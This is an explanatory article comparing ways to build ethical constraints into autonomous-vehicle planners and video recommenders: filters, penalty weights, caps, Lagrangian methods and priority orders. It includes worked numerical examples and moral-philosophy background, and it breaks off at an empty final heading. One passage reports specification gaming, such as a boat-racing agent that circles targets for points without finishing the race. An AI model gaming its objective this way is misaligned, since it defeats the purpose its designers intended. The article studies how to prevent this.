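# Trade-offs between maximising an objective and respecting ethical constraints in autonomous vehicles and recommender systems

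## Objectives, constraints and how cars and recommenders choose

Autonomous vehicles and recommender systems make choices on people's behalf. An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver. A recommender system picks which films, videos or posts a person sees next on a streaming service or social network. Both are in everyday use. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, reported more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). TikTok, the short-video app, reports more than a billion users a month in an undated introduction to its recommendation system.

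Engineers design each system to maximise a quantity, such as progress along the route for a car or viewing time for a recommender. They also want each system to respect limits that do not come from that quantity, such as not endangering people or not showing children unsuitable material. A conflict arises whenever the highest-scoring option breaks one of these limits.

### Objective, constraint, policy

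The objective is the quantity the system should maximise. A constraint is a limit on what the system may do, set independently of the objective. The policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action in each situation.

When a car comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road, its software might compare three trajectories, meaning planned paths with a speed at each moment. The car could stay behind the cyclist, overtake at once with a gap of half a metre, or wait for an oncoming van to pass and then overtake with a gap of 1.5 metres. Compared with staying behind, overtaking at once saves 12 seconds and overtaking after the van saves 7. If the objective is time saved and there is no constraint, the policy picks the half-metre pass. If a constraint requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres, the policy picks the later, wider pass, which saves 5 seconds less.

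The film case has the same structure. On a ten-year-old's account, a recommender predicts 95 minutes of viewing for a slasher film and 70 for an animated adventure. A constraint against adult-rated films on children's accounts excludes the slasher film, so the adventure ranks first and predicted viewing falls by 25 minutes.

Let A be the set of available options, C the set of options the constraint permits, and G(a) the value of the objective for option a. The policy picks the option with the highest G(a) among those in both A and C. The loss from the constraint is the highest G in A minus the highest G among the options in both A and C. This loss is zero whenever the best available option is permitted, as it nearly always is on an empty road. The policy is undefined when C permits nothing in A.

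This version of the policy uses the constraint as a filter to remove options before applying the objective. Designers can instead subtract a penalty from the objective, cap the probability of harm or rank their aims by priority.

### How a car chooses

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Perception software uses sensor data to identify objects, with their type, position and velocity, and to mark where the car can drive. Prediction software forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. A planner then produces a safe and comfortable trajectory, and a controller converts it into steering, throttle and brake commands. The cycle repeats with new sensor data.

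Planning often has two steps, generating trajectories and scoring them. Early learned planners produced only one trajectory. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) points to two weaknesses: a single trajectory cannot represent the several reasonable ways of driving through a scene, and there is no alternative to compare it with. Many newer planners therefore generate a set of candidates. This also makes constraints easier to apply, because a filter can remove the candidates that violate a constraint and leave the next best, whereas it can only accept or reject a single trajectory.

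Developers have also been merging the modules. A perception module tuned on its own may get better at detection without helping the planner much, which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes to brittle interfaces between modules. Training the modules together, "end to end", ties them to the final driving behaviour. But a rule about cyclists requires the system to represent a cyclist as an object with a position, which an end-to-end model may not do. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains its model end to end but keeps explicit representations of objects and road layout, partly so that it can check trajectories while the car drives. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end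 systems brings risks. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since a shortcut would help its newer rivals catch up.

A constraint can enter this cycle at several points. During training in simulation, rewards and penalties shape the policy before the car reaches a road. At the generating step, engineers can keep the planner from proposing certain trajectories. At the scoring step, a trajectory can lose points for a close pass. After scoring, a separate check can reject the highest-scoring trajectory. Waymo uses an onboard validation layer as a "hard backstop" that tests every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. The layer is itself an AI system, though, so it may not catch every breach. All of these points except training also rely on perception. If the software has not detected the cyclist, the planner will treat a trajectory that passes 30 centimetres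 away as satisfying the constraint.

### How a recommender chooses

A recommender starts with far more options than a car does. *E2E-GRec* (2025) describes the usual pipeline, in which a fast retrieval step cuts billions of items to a small set of candidates, a heavier model scores these for clicks or viewing time, and a last step rearranges the list for aims such as diversity, fairness and revenue. In one product, described in Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model selects about 1,000 videos. Other models predict the user's responses, including how long they will watch a video and how likely they are to share, hide or report it. The system then computes a relevance score for the top 200 and ranks them.

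Researchers call these measurable responses engagement, and platforms use it as a stand-in for whether people are glad they watched. *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (He, 2025), from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou, starts from the premise that no single signal fully captures user satisfaction. It nevertheless reports its success as a 1.39% rise in time spent in the app and a 0.196% rise in a seven-day measure of user retention.

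Here too, a constraint can apply early or late. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* describes one at the gathering step, where the system leaves out posts that break the company's standards or its recommendation guidelines. These posts cannot return later, however long their predicted viewing time. On Facebook Video, Meta applies integrity measures at the end, to the ranked results. TikTok admits only videos that have passed moderation to the pool, then applies further rules at various later points.

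A limit can also be built into the score. When Twitter (now X) released its ranking formula, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted the high weight on predicted negative feedback, such as a click on "not interested in this tweet". This helps users who dislike what they are shown, but does little for a ten-year-old who loves a slasher film and never clicks the button. Predicted dislike is still part of the objective because it comes from the same user's reactions, so a constraint for children has to be based on something other than those reactions.

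### Why an optimiser uses what its designers leave unstated

Suppose the car's planner generates 1,000 trajectories, and ten of them pass dangerously close to the cyclist. A planner that chose at random would pick one of those ten 1% of the time. But if those ten are also the quickest, a planner that maximises time saved will pick one of them every time. This happens even though its objective doesn't reward danger, because the objective gives no value to the distance from the cyclist, and the planner will give up any amount of that distance to save a fraction of a second. A better search makes this worse, because a larger set of trajectories is more likely to include one that improves the objective slightly by sacrificing something the objective leaves out.

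AI researchers call it specification gaming when a system does well on its objective as written but defeats the objective's purpose. Rossi and Mattei (2018), in *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, take several cases from a list collected by researchers at the AI company DeepMind. In one, a learning agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets, so it circled through the same targets repeatedly instead of properly running the race. The designers presumably assumed that a high score meant a good race. A recommender that maximises viewing time can fail in the same way, by filling a person's evening without serving its intended purpose.

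Rossi and Mattei propose setting limits on an AI system's choices instead of continuing to repair its objective. They call the result "ethically bounded" AI and model it on how people ordinarily choose. A driver may want to get home as fast as possible, but law and social norms limit the speed, and those limits take priority over the preference. Similarly, a parent may not want a recommender to suggest certain types of film to a child, even if such a film would earn the system a high reward. In both cases, the limit is independent of what the system or its user is trying to achieve.

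Rossi and Mattei describe two ways to build an ethical boundary into software. In the first, the software learns the boundary from examples, such as films a parent has approved or refused. The second represents both preferences and ethics as conditional rankings, known as CP-nets, with entries like "if the car is a convertible, prefer red". The software measures the distance between a CP-net for the user's preferences and another for the ethical priorities. If the distance is below a threshold, it follows the user's preferences. Otherwise, it works through the user's ranking until it reaches an option within a second threshold of the ethical one. This makes the boundary soft, because preferences may depart from the ethical ranking by an amount that somebody has to choose.

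Constraints can also leave out things people want. "Leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres" omits a person on an electric scooter, and an optimiser will exploit that omission as readily as any other. But listing a few things the system must never do is easier than writing an objective that gives everything people care about its proper weight. Rossi and Mattei also warn that a system made of safe parts may not itself be safe, which is a concern for a car whose perception, prediction and planning each meet their own standard.

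### Goals and side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick drew the same distinction in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). His formula is very close to the policy above: among the acts that do not violate constraints C, "act so as to maximize goal G". He contrasted this with a "utilitarianism of rights", which moves C into the goal and aims for as few violations as possible. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Punishing a person known to be innocent might calm the mob and prevent many worse wrongs. The punishment is then justified if the goal is to minimise violations, but a side constraint forbids it.

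An engineer can face a version of this problem. Suppose a recommender system could show one violent clip to one child and gain data that would keep five other children from seeing such clips. If its objective is to minimise exposures, it shows the clip. If it is constrained never to show a violent clip to a child, it doesn't, and five children see one later.

Consequentialists, who judge acts by the states of affairs they bring about, find the second answer hard to defend. If exposure is bad enough to forbid, they ask, why accept five exposures to avoid one? Nozick himself asked whether side constraints are irrational for this reason. He replied that people are separate. Someone can sensibly accept pain at the dentist to avoid worse pain later, because the same person suffers the pain and gets the benefit. The innocent man and the townspeople are not parts of a larger social being that does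 both, so punishing him only uses him for the benefit of others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian need not believe in any social being. He can hold that reducing total harm is rational in general, and that going to the dentist to avoid worse pain later is the one-person case. Richard Yetter Chappell's *A New Paradox of Deontology* (2020) raises a different objection to constraints. Anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one person to prevent five killings seems committed to preferring that the five killings happen, which is an odd preference. Defenders of constraints have not settled on one answer. Steuwer's *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2023) bases the constraint on the relation between the agent and the particular person the agent would wrong. Portmore argues that a consequentialism that ranks outcomes differently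 for each agent accounts for such restrictions better than side constraints do.

Part of this debate applies only awkwardly to machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes one influential account on which each agent must avoid doing wrong themselves, whatever others then do. But a platform that spares the first child and exposes the next five has committed all five exposures itself. Some deontologists would still forbid the first exposure, since their rule forbids a wrong even when committing it would reduce the agent's own future wrongs.

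Designers can justify firm constraints without winning this argument. The same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that some consequentialists assess rules instead of single acts, and there is a good case for the rule "never show it" on those terms. The claim that one exposure will prevent five is the system's own prediction, and a system that searches for beneficial exceptions will tend to find the cases where its prediction is too optimistic. How firm the rule should be is a separate question. Nozick left open whether constraints may be broken to prevent a catastrophe. The answer is easier for a solid white line in the road, which a car should cross to avoid hitting a child.

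### What separates the car from the recommender

The plainest difference between cars and recommenders is how much time they have to apply a constraint. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, and a bad trajectory can injure someone within a second or two. Waymo finds that vision-language models, which it uses for slower reasoning about unusual scenes, are too slow for real-time control. Any constraint meant to stop a collision must therefore run in the fast part of the system, in a form that engineers settled beforehand. A recommender platform has more time. TikTok uses software and human moderators to screen each video on upload, before the recommender can pick it.

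The harms from cars and recommenders differ in how reversible they are. A platform can withdraw a clip after the first complaints and protect every later viewer, though not the child who has already seen it. One unsuitable recommendation often does little damage, and much of the concern is about harm that builds up over weeks, whereas a single crash can kill.

The harms also fall on different people. A recommender mostly affects its own user, who may have chosen the service and can usually hide an item or leave, though others can suffer if a feed spreads a rumour about them. A car puts its passengers at risk, along with people who never agreed to that risk. These include vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, who have no vehicle body around them. Slower driving lengthens the passenger's trip and mostly protects other people.

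A recommender can usually withhold an item without much consequence because it has hundreds of other candidates. TikTok already swaps out videos that resemble each other too closely. Withholding can do harm, for example when a filter hides health advice from a teenager who needs it, but an empty slot in a feed injures nobody. A moving car has no similarly safe way to do nothing. At 50 kilometres an hour on a dry road, hard braking takes about two seconds and another 14 metres, and a driver close behind may not stop in time. Staying in lane also carries risks, as does standing still in a motorway lane after braking. If a validation layer rejects every trajectory on the list, the car will still follow some path, so its designers have to decide beforehand which one.

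## Choosing the form of the constraint

A designer who wants to keep unsuitable videos away from a child can build that limit into a recommender as a filter, a penalty, a cap or a priority order. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) reviews attempts to build ethics into reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Many of these attempts add ethics as another reward alongside profit or efficiency. Others penalise unethical behaviour without rewarding ethical behaviour, which is closer to a constraint.

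The four forms of constraint can lead a recommender to choose different videos from the same list. Suppose it has five candidates for one slot on a child's account.

| Video | Predicted watch minutes | Probability of being unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.20 |
| B | 8 | 0.05 |
| C | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| D | 7 | 0.01 |
| E | 3 | 0.001 |

With no constraint, the recommender picks A. Below, G(a) is the predicted minutes of video a, and p(a) is the probability that it is unsuitable.

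### Filter

A filter applies a yes-or-no test and then ignores it:

maximise G(a) over the videos a that pass the test

If the test is an adult rating, which only A has, the filter removes A and the recommender picks B. This guarantees that no adult-rated video reaches the child, however long its predicted watch time, and the designer needs only the ratings. But B still has a one-in-twenty chance of being unsuitable, perhaps because somebody rated it wrongly, and the filter treats B exactly like E.

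In reinforcement learning, a filter that blocks unsafe actions is called a shield. It can forbid actions, but it cannot give a system a task. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, imagines a delivery robot that crosses a narrow bridge. The robot must not push anyone off, and it must rescue anyone who has fallen in. A shield can prevent the pushing, but the rescue is a task, so Dargasz trains the robot for it separately.

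Filters that check one action at a time also don't account for where a series of permitted actions leads. A delivery van could pass every check on its way down a narrow street, then reach the far end, where every remaining move is forbidden.

### Weighted penalty

A penalty puts harm and watch time on one scale:

maximise G(a) − w × p(a)

The weight w is an exchange rate. At w = 20, a probability of 0.05 costs a video one minute. The scores at four weights are:

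| Weight | A | B | C | D | E | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 2.99 | A |
| 20 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 2.98 | B |
| 100 | −10.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 2.9 | D |
| 500 | −90.0 | −17.0 | −7.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | E |

The recommender picks A up to a weight of about 13, B up to 25, D up to about 444, and E above that. It never picks C, because C beats B only at weights above 30 and beats D only at weights below 20. On a graph of minutes against probability, the straight line from D to B passes through 7.5 minutes at a probability of 0.03, and C is just below it at 7.4 minutes.

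This is a general weakness. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, explain that a fixed penalty reaches only the points on the outer edge of a trade-off curve and misses any that lie in a dent. In their example, the aim is to make cos(x) as small as possible while keeping sin(x) below a limit, for angles from 0 to 90 degrees. Every penalty weight below 1 gives 90 degrees, which breaks the limit, and every weight above 1 gives 0 degrees, which obeys the limit but makes cos(x) as large as possible. No weight reliably gives the angle at which sin(x) equals the limit. If the problem is convex, which roughly means that the curve has no dents, the right weight recovers the constrained answer, provided that it is known.

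Finding the right weight can take a lot of computation, because designers can't tell from the weight how much harm will result. Ramirez and colleagues replicate a case in which the designer wanted a neural network to use no more than half of its parameters, and adjusting the penalty to achieve this took seven full training runs. They also worry about accountability, because lowering the weight relaxes the requirement but can pass for routine tuning. In the video example, a platform that lowers w from 30 to 20 switches from D to B and makes an unsuitable video five times as likely, without changing any published limit.

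A penalty guarantees only that no other video on the list offers more minutes than the chosen one without a higher probability of harm. That may be enough when the harm is mild and people want to trade it against something else. Ramirez and colleagues don't object to penalties for soft preferences. A penalty also always produces a choice, even when every video on the list is bad.

### Cap

A cap states the permitted level of harm directly. Applied to each choice, with a limit d, it reads:

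maximise G(a) subject to p(a) ≤ d

With d = 0.03, the recommender picks video C, which no penalty could make it choose. The cap is a filter with a numerical test, and it keeps every choice within the limit as long as the probabilities are right. If one in ten videos scored at 0.03 is actually unsuitable, the real risk is 0.1, well above the cap. Whether 0.03 is a defensible limit is a separate question.

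A cap can instead apply to the average over many choices, which lets the recommender mix options. If it shows B half the time and D half the time, the average probability is exactly 0.03 and the average watch time is 7.5 minutes, a little longer than C's.

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a system that is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a known probability. The constrained version adds a cost with a budget:

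maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

Here r is the reward and c the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ at step t. E is the expected value, and γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. The search is over policies, which may choose actions at random.

A common way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ. This is a penalty weight that the software adjusts as it goes:

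L = E[G] − λ × (E[p] − d)

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured average of p − d))

The policy is chosen to maximise L. After each round, the second line raises λ if harm is over the limit and lowers it if harm is under, with step size η. In the example, λ starts at 0, so the recommender picks A, which exceeds the limit. When λ rises past 13, it switches to B, which is still over. Past 25, it switches to D, which is under, so λ falls and the recommender goes back to B. λ therefore hovers around 25. At exactly 25, B and D both give L = 7.5, while C gives 7.4. This value of λ is also the marginal effect of the limit on watch time, so raising the limit by 0.01 would add a quarter of a minute.

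Using the 25 as a fixed penalty weight does not guarantee that the recommender stays within the cap, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) shows. At that weight, B, D and every mixture of them get the same score, so a recommender that maximises the score could show B every time and exceed the cap. Learning algorithms can run into the same problem and swing between showing only B and showing only D without settling. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues make use of this swinging in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They give the policy the current multiplier as an input, keep updating the multiplier while the system runs, and prove that the resulting actions follow the optimal mixture.

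One drawback of average caps, even when the mathematics works, is randomness. The blog post acknowledges that it is hard to get people to accept a policy that chooses at random, both on a website and in a car, because it raises questions of accountability and explanation. A parent who asks why a child saw B will not like hearing that it was chosen at random. Ruling out randomness is also difficult, because even checking whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it quickly for every large problem.

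The other is that harmless cases can offset harmful ones. In an example from the same post, one situation offers only a harmless action, which earns a point. The other offers a profitable but harmful action, which loses a point. The constraint is that the average score must not fall below zero. If the second situation makes up half of all cases or fewer, the best policy takes the harmful action every time. If it makes up 90%, the policy has to refrain in 89% of those cases. Whether the system may harm a particular child would therefore depend on how many harmless cases it handles elsewhere.

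### Priority order

A priority order needs neither an exchange rate nor a limit:

first minimise p(a); among the videos that tie, maximise G(a)

The recommender picks E. Compared with D, this gives up four minutes of viewing to lower the probability of harm by 0.009. No gain in watch time can justify any increase in that probability.

But ties are rare when software estimates probabilities to several decimal places, so the lower aim hardly ever affects the choice of video. E would beat a 90-minute film whose probability was 0.0011.

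Designers can soften the priority order by treating all probabilities up to some tolerance as tied. With a tolerance of 0.03, C, D and E tie on safety and C wins on minutes, just as it does under the per-choice cap. But if every video is over the limit, the cap permits none of them, while a priority order still picks the one with the lowest probability. Some engineers propose rulebooks for cars that extend this idea to a long list of ranked rules.

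### Averages and bad episodes

*Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* (Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026) compares several of these forms in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and looks for food. In one test, killing a harmless creature such as a cow counted as a violation. An agent with no constraint scored 37 points on average and killed at least one such creature in 95% of its games.

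The researchers trained other agents in four ways. The first group faced fixed penalties, and in some versions the game ended after too many violations. The second faced penalties with a range of weights, and the third had a Lagrangian cap on average violations. The fourth had a softened priority order, under which points counted only while violations in each game stayed within a budget for that game.

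The four methods were indistinguishable on average, and each lost about 16% of its score when violations were brought close to zero. They differed when the researchers compared individual games played by agents with similar average scores. The agent with a budget of one violation per game exceeded it in 0.4% of games. The Lagrangian agent committed more than one violation in 1.3% of games, and the weighted-penalty agent did so in 13.8%, although it also scored about a point higher. In a second test, which limited how much wood the agent could cut, the agent with the per-game budget exceeded the limit in 10% of games and the Lagrangian agent in 55%.

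The evidence comes from one game with three training runs per setting, and one run in the wood test collapsed. A survival game is also very different from a video feed. But the reason for the result is general, since a method that controls only an average can still allow a few very bad games. Singh and colleagues think an average cap is fine for something like a bandwidth budget, where underuse on one day offsets overuse on another. Harm to one child, however, is not offset by another child being unharmed.

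### When a penalty can replace a constraint

Engineers have reason to prefer penalties because standard training software is designed for a single reward. It therefore helps to know when a large enough penalty gives the same behaviour as a constraint.

A fixed penalty often has the same effect as a filter. If A is the only forbidden video and its predicted watch time is 2 minutes longer than that of the best permitted video, any penalty above 2 minutes has the same effect as removing A. The penalty has to exceed the loss from the constraint, which changes from list to list. If tomorrow's candidates include a forbidden video with 60 predicted minutes and no permitted video above 8, a penalty of 10 minutes will fail. To set a fixed penalty that works for every list, the designer has to know the largest loss in advance.

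A priority order can work in a similar way. Researchers who study ethical multi-objective decision processes give the system one reward for its task and another for ethical conduct. Their "ethical embedding", which Dargasz traces to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, adds the two rewards, weighting the ethical one heavily enough that every policy with the highest total is also ethically optimal. In the video example, any weight above about 444 is enough and selects E. A sufficient weight always exists when there are finitely many states and actions, but it may be very large. Adding a sixth video with 7 minutes and a probability of 0.0011 would raise the required weight to 40,000.

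Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, apply a stricter test, asking whether a reward that depends only on the current state and action can rank all policies correctly, including the poor ones. They use this test because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare the imperfect policies that training does find. They prove that a single reward passes only if the rule for combining the objectives amounts to a weighted sum. Priority orders and caps fail, except in trivial cases such as a cap that every policy already meets.

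The five videos show why. At a weight of 500, E scores highest. A policy that shows A in 4% of slots and E in the rest averages 3.28 minutes with a probability of about 0.009, slightly below D's 0.01. A priority order therefore ranks this policy above D, but the penalty ranks it below, with a score of −1.2 against D's 2.0. A weight above about 3,600 would make the two rankings of this pair agree, but a mixture whose probability is still closer to D's would need a higher weight, so no single weight works for every mixture.

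Mixtures are also a problem for average caps. Skalse and Abate show that no reward of this kind makes a random policy the only optimal one. For example, any reward that makes the mixture of B and D optimal also makes it optimal to show B every time.

One could require the reward only to rank the right policy first, instead of ranking every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate agree that this weaker test is easy to pass for any fixed, non-random policy. For example, a reward of 0 for video C and −1 for every other video makes C the winner. But the designer must already know that C is the answer, which the software was supposed to work out.

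The more useful escape is memory. Sootla and colleagues add a running safety budget z to the state, and *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) gives their reward as:

r(s, a) while z ≥ 0, and −∞ once z < 0

A run that exceeds its budget then scores lower than any run that stays within it, so the penalty acts as a hard limit on the total harm in each run. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) extends the approach to several budgets at once, such as fuel and danger. Skalse and Abate prove their limits for rewards that do not depend on past events, so an engineer can avoid many of those limits by recording how much harm has already occurred, although this makes the problem larger.

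### A planner that keeps task and ethics apart

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, leave the reward alone and add the constraint separately. Their planner solves:

maximise V^π subject to ρ(π)

V^π is the expected total reward of a policy π. The "moral principle" ρ maps a whole policy to true or false. For a car, one model holds the map, speeds and travel times, and another holds the information the principle needs, such as which speeds are hazardous near pedestrians. The planner calculates how often a policy would take each action in each state. For the principles tested, this turns the task into a linear programme, which existing software solves routinely. Because the planner plans the whole route, it can avoid a street where every later action would be forbidden.

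They try three principles, each a deliberately simple version of an ethical theory. Under "divine command theory", the policy must have no chance of entering a forbidden state, so the constraint is a filter on the whole plan. Under "prima facie duties", neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must stay within a tolerance, so the constraint is a cap on an average. Under "virtue ethics", the car may do only what a moral exemplar did in the same state, so the constraint is a filter that lists the permitted actions.

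The planner also gives a way to measure what a constraint costs. Svegliato and colleagues call it the price of morality:

ψ = ‖V^(π*ρ) − V^(π*)‖∞

Here π*ρ is the best policy that satisfies the principle, and π* is the best policy without it. The double bars with the infinity sign mean the largest difference across all states. The formula therefore reports the worst starting point, and a car could have a high price because of one difficult street. With a single slot to fill, there is only one state, and the price is just the lost minutes:

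| Form | Setting | Choice | Minutes | Probability of harm | Price in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | No adult rating | B | 8 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Penalty | Weight 100 | D | 7 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Cap on each choice | 0.03 | C | 7.4 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| Cap on the average | 0.03 | B and D equally | 7.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| Priority order | No tolerance | E | 3 | 0.001 | 7 |

In *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (2020), a short earlier paper by the same three researchers, a simulated robot crosses a library without getting too loud or too close to people. Taking the longer path reduces its performance on its objective by 15.2%.

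The driving simulations use a small city with speed limits of 25 miles an hour on streets, 45 on county roads and 75 on highways. The car can drive at the limit, 10 miles an hour under it or 10 over. It meets heavy pedestrian traffic 20% of the time. Its reward depends on travel time. The table gives the price of morality on three trips, as a percentage of the value of the unconstrained policy.

| Principle | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
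|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Also below the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplar | Cautious speeds | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Exemplar | Also no highways or crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

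The unconstrained car speeds all the way, so much of the loss from adding constraints comes from obeying the speed limit. On the first trip, obeying the limit causes a loss of 14.55%, and slowing down around pedestrians adds about 6.6 percentage points. The loss would be much smaller if measured against a law-abiding driver. It also depends heavily on the trip. Avoiding highways and places such as the school and the college causes a loss of 30.28% on the third trip and 94.43% on the second, so a designer who tested only one route could badly misjudge the effect.

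Forbidding hazardous speeds and copying a cautious driver come from different ethical theories, but their rows are identical, so here they worsen the objective by exactly the same amount. The duties rows show what a cap on the average does in a car. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road when few pedestrians are about. The planner sets the probability of speeding so that it uses up the tolerance, as in the mixture of B and D.

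Svegliato and colleagues also ran a small user study in which seven experts in planning and robotics had to make a simulated car follow two rules. The car could drive fast in light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. It could never drive fast in heavy traffic. Each expert did this twice, once by editing the reward and once by filling in the duties principle. Every policy from the duties version was optimal and met the rules. Most of the edited rewards produced a car that broke the rules or was slower than necessary. The duties version took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for editing the reward.

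The study had only seven participants, and its task suited the planner. "At most once on average" is already a cap, so the experts could enter it in the planner almost as written, whereas editing the reward meant searching for a weight that produced it. Still, designers often receive requirements as stated limits, and in those cases the study fits what Ramirez and colleagues argue about the effort of tuning.

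The planner's map can be wrong, and its ethical principle can have gaps, such as covering pedestrians but not wildlife. Svegliato and colleagues suggest listing such gaps in the owner's manual.

Sometimes no policy satisfies the principle. For example, a cap of 0.0005 would exclude all five videos. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable. They advise the developer to reconsider the system's moral implications, and then perhaps to extend the decision-making model or adjust the ethical context, if that seems safe. For the recommender, extending the model could mean adding an option to show nothing, and adjusting the context could mean raising the cap. Either change requires a developer, so a car already on the road needs a fallback, which could be a priority order that selects the least harmful option left.

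## Setting a limit when harm is only probable

Even the safest of the five videos had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsuitable, and every car trip carries some chance of hitting someone. Designers therefore can't apply the rule "never harm anyone" until someone decides how likely a harm must be for the rule to forbid it. Philosophers face the same problem with absolute constraints, which are rules that no amount of benefit can override, such as "never kill an innocent person".

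### Zero risk, certainty or a threshold

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, considered three ways of applying an absolute constraint to an act that might violate it, and rejected all three. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, extended the argument to every theory that ranks one consideration above any amount of another, including the priority order used to pick video E.

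If any chance of violating a constraint rules out an act, almost no act is permitted. Huemer points out that whatever you do now might break a promise you have forgotten. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of driving a friend to the airport, which carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. *Duty and Doubt* gives a more trivial example, a trip to the shops for chocolate.

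If the constraint applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies. A car could then overtake a cyclist despite a 99% chance of hitting them, provided that overtaking saved enough time.

An obvious compromise is to set a threshold, such as a 0.1% chance of killing someone, but it is unclear why the figure should be 0.1% rather than 0.2% or 0.01%. A threshold also causes problems when there is more than one risky act, as Smith and Jackson's best-known case shows. Two skiers are heading down a mountain on separate paths, and each will set off an avalanche that kills a different group of ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier responsible. You believe that you should shoot a skier who means to kill, but must never shoot one who is unaware of the danger, and you cannot tell which description fits either skier.

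If the threshold is 10% and each skier independently has a 9% chance of being innocent, you may shoot either one but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 2 × 0.09 − 0.09², or about 17%. Judging each shot separately doesn't avoid this problem, because a good enough marksman could kill both skiers with one bullet. That shot would have about a 17% chance of killing an innocent person, and it would be odd if using a second bullet made killing both acceptable.

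Huemer prefers an example from criminal justice, since many absolutists would allow shooting even an innocent skier who endangers others. Suppose a court may never punish someone with more than a 5% chance of being innocent. To be very careful, it convicts only when the chance is below a thousandth of that, or 1 in 20,000. If the chance is close to 1 in 20,000 in each of a million convictions, about 50 innocent people still go to prison.

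Applying the zero-risk rule only to intended harm would do little to constrain cars and recommenders. Nobody intends a car to hit a cyclist, so the rule would allow a car to pass ten centimetres from one. The case for restricting the rule this way is that people can be fairly sure of their own intentions. Huemer doubts that the restricted rule works even for people, because they sometimes deliberately harm someone who may or may not be innocent.

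### How small risks add up

Suppose every video on a child's account has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsuitable. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one unsuitable video among n videos is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Videos watched | Chance of at least one unsuitable video | Average number of unsuitable videos |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1 |
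| 50,000 | 99.3% | 5 |

A child who watches 50 short videos a day reaches 10,000 in under seven months. If each video has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsuitable, children will by then have seen an average of one unsuitable video each. About 37% will have seen none, 37% one and 26% more than one. To keep a child's chance of seeing any unsuitable video below 1% over 10,000 videos, the platform would need to limit the probability for each video to about 1 in a million.

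The same arithmetic applies to cars. If each manoeuvre has a 1 in a million chance of injuring someone, the chance of at least one injury over a million manoeuvres is again 63%. A fleet that drove 200 million miles, with one such manoeuvre per mile, would injure about 200 people.

The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, but software failures often aren't, because one fault can affect many decisions at once. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a system has a fault that makes all 10,000 videos unsuitable. Each video still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsuitable, and the average is still one per child, but the chance of at least one falls from 63% to 0.01%. A designer who limited only that chance would prefer this system, even though a failure would make every video unsuitable, so the average and the worst case need limits too.

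### Where a threshold could come from

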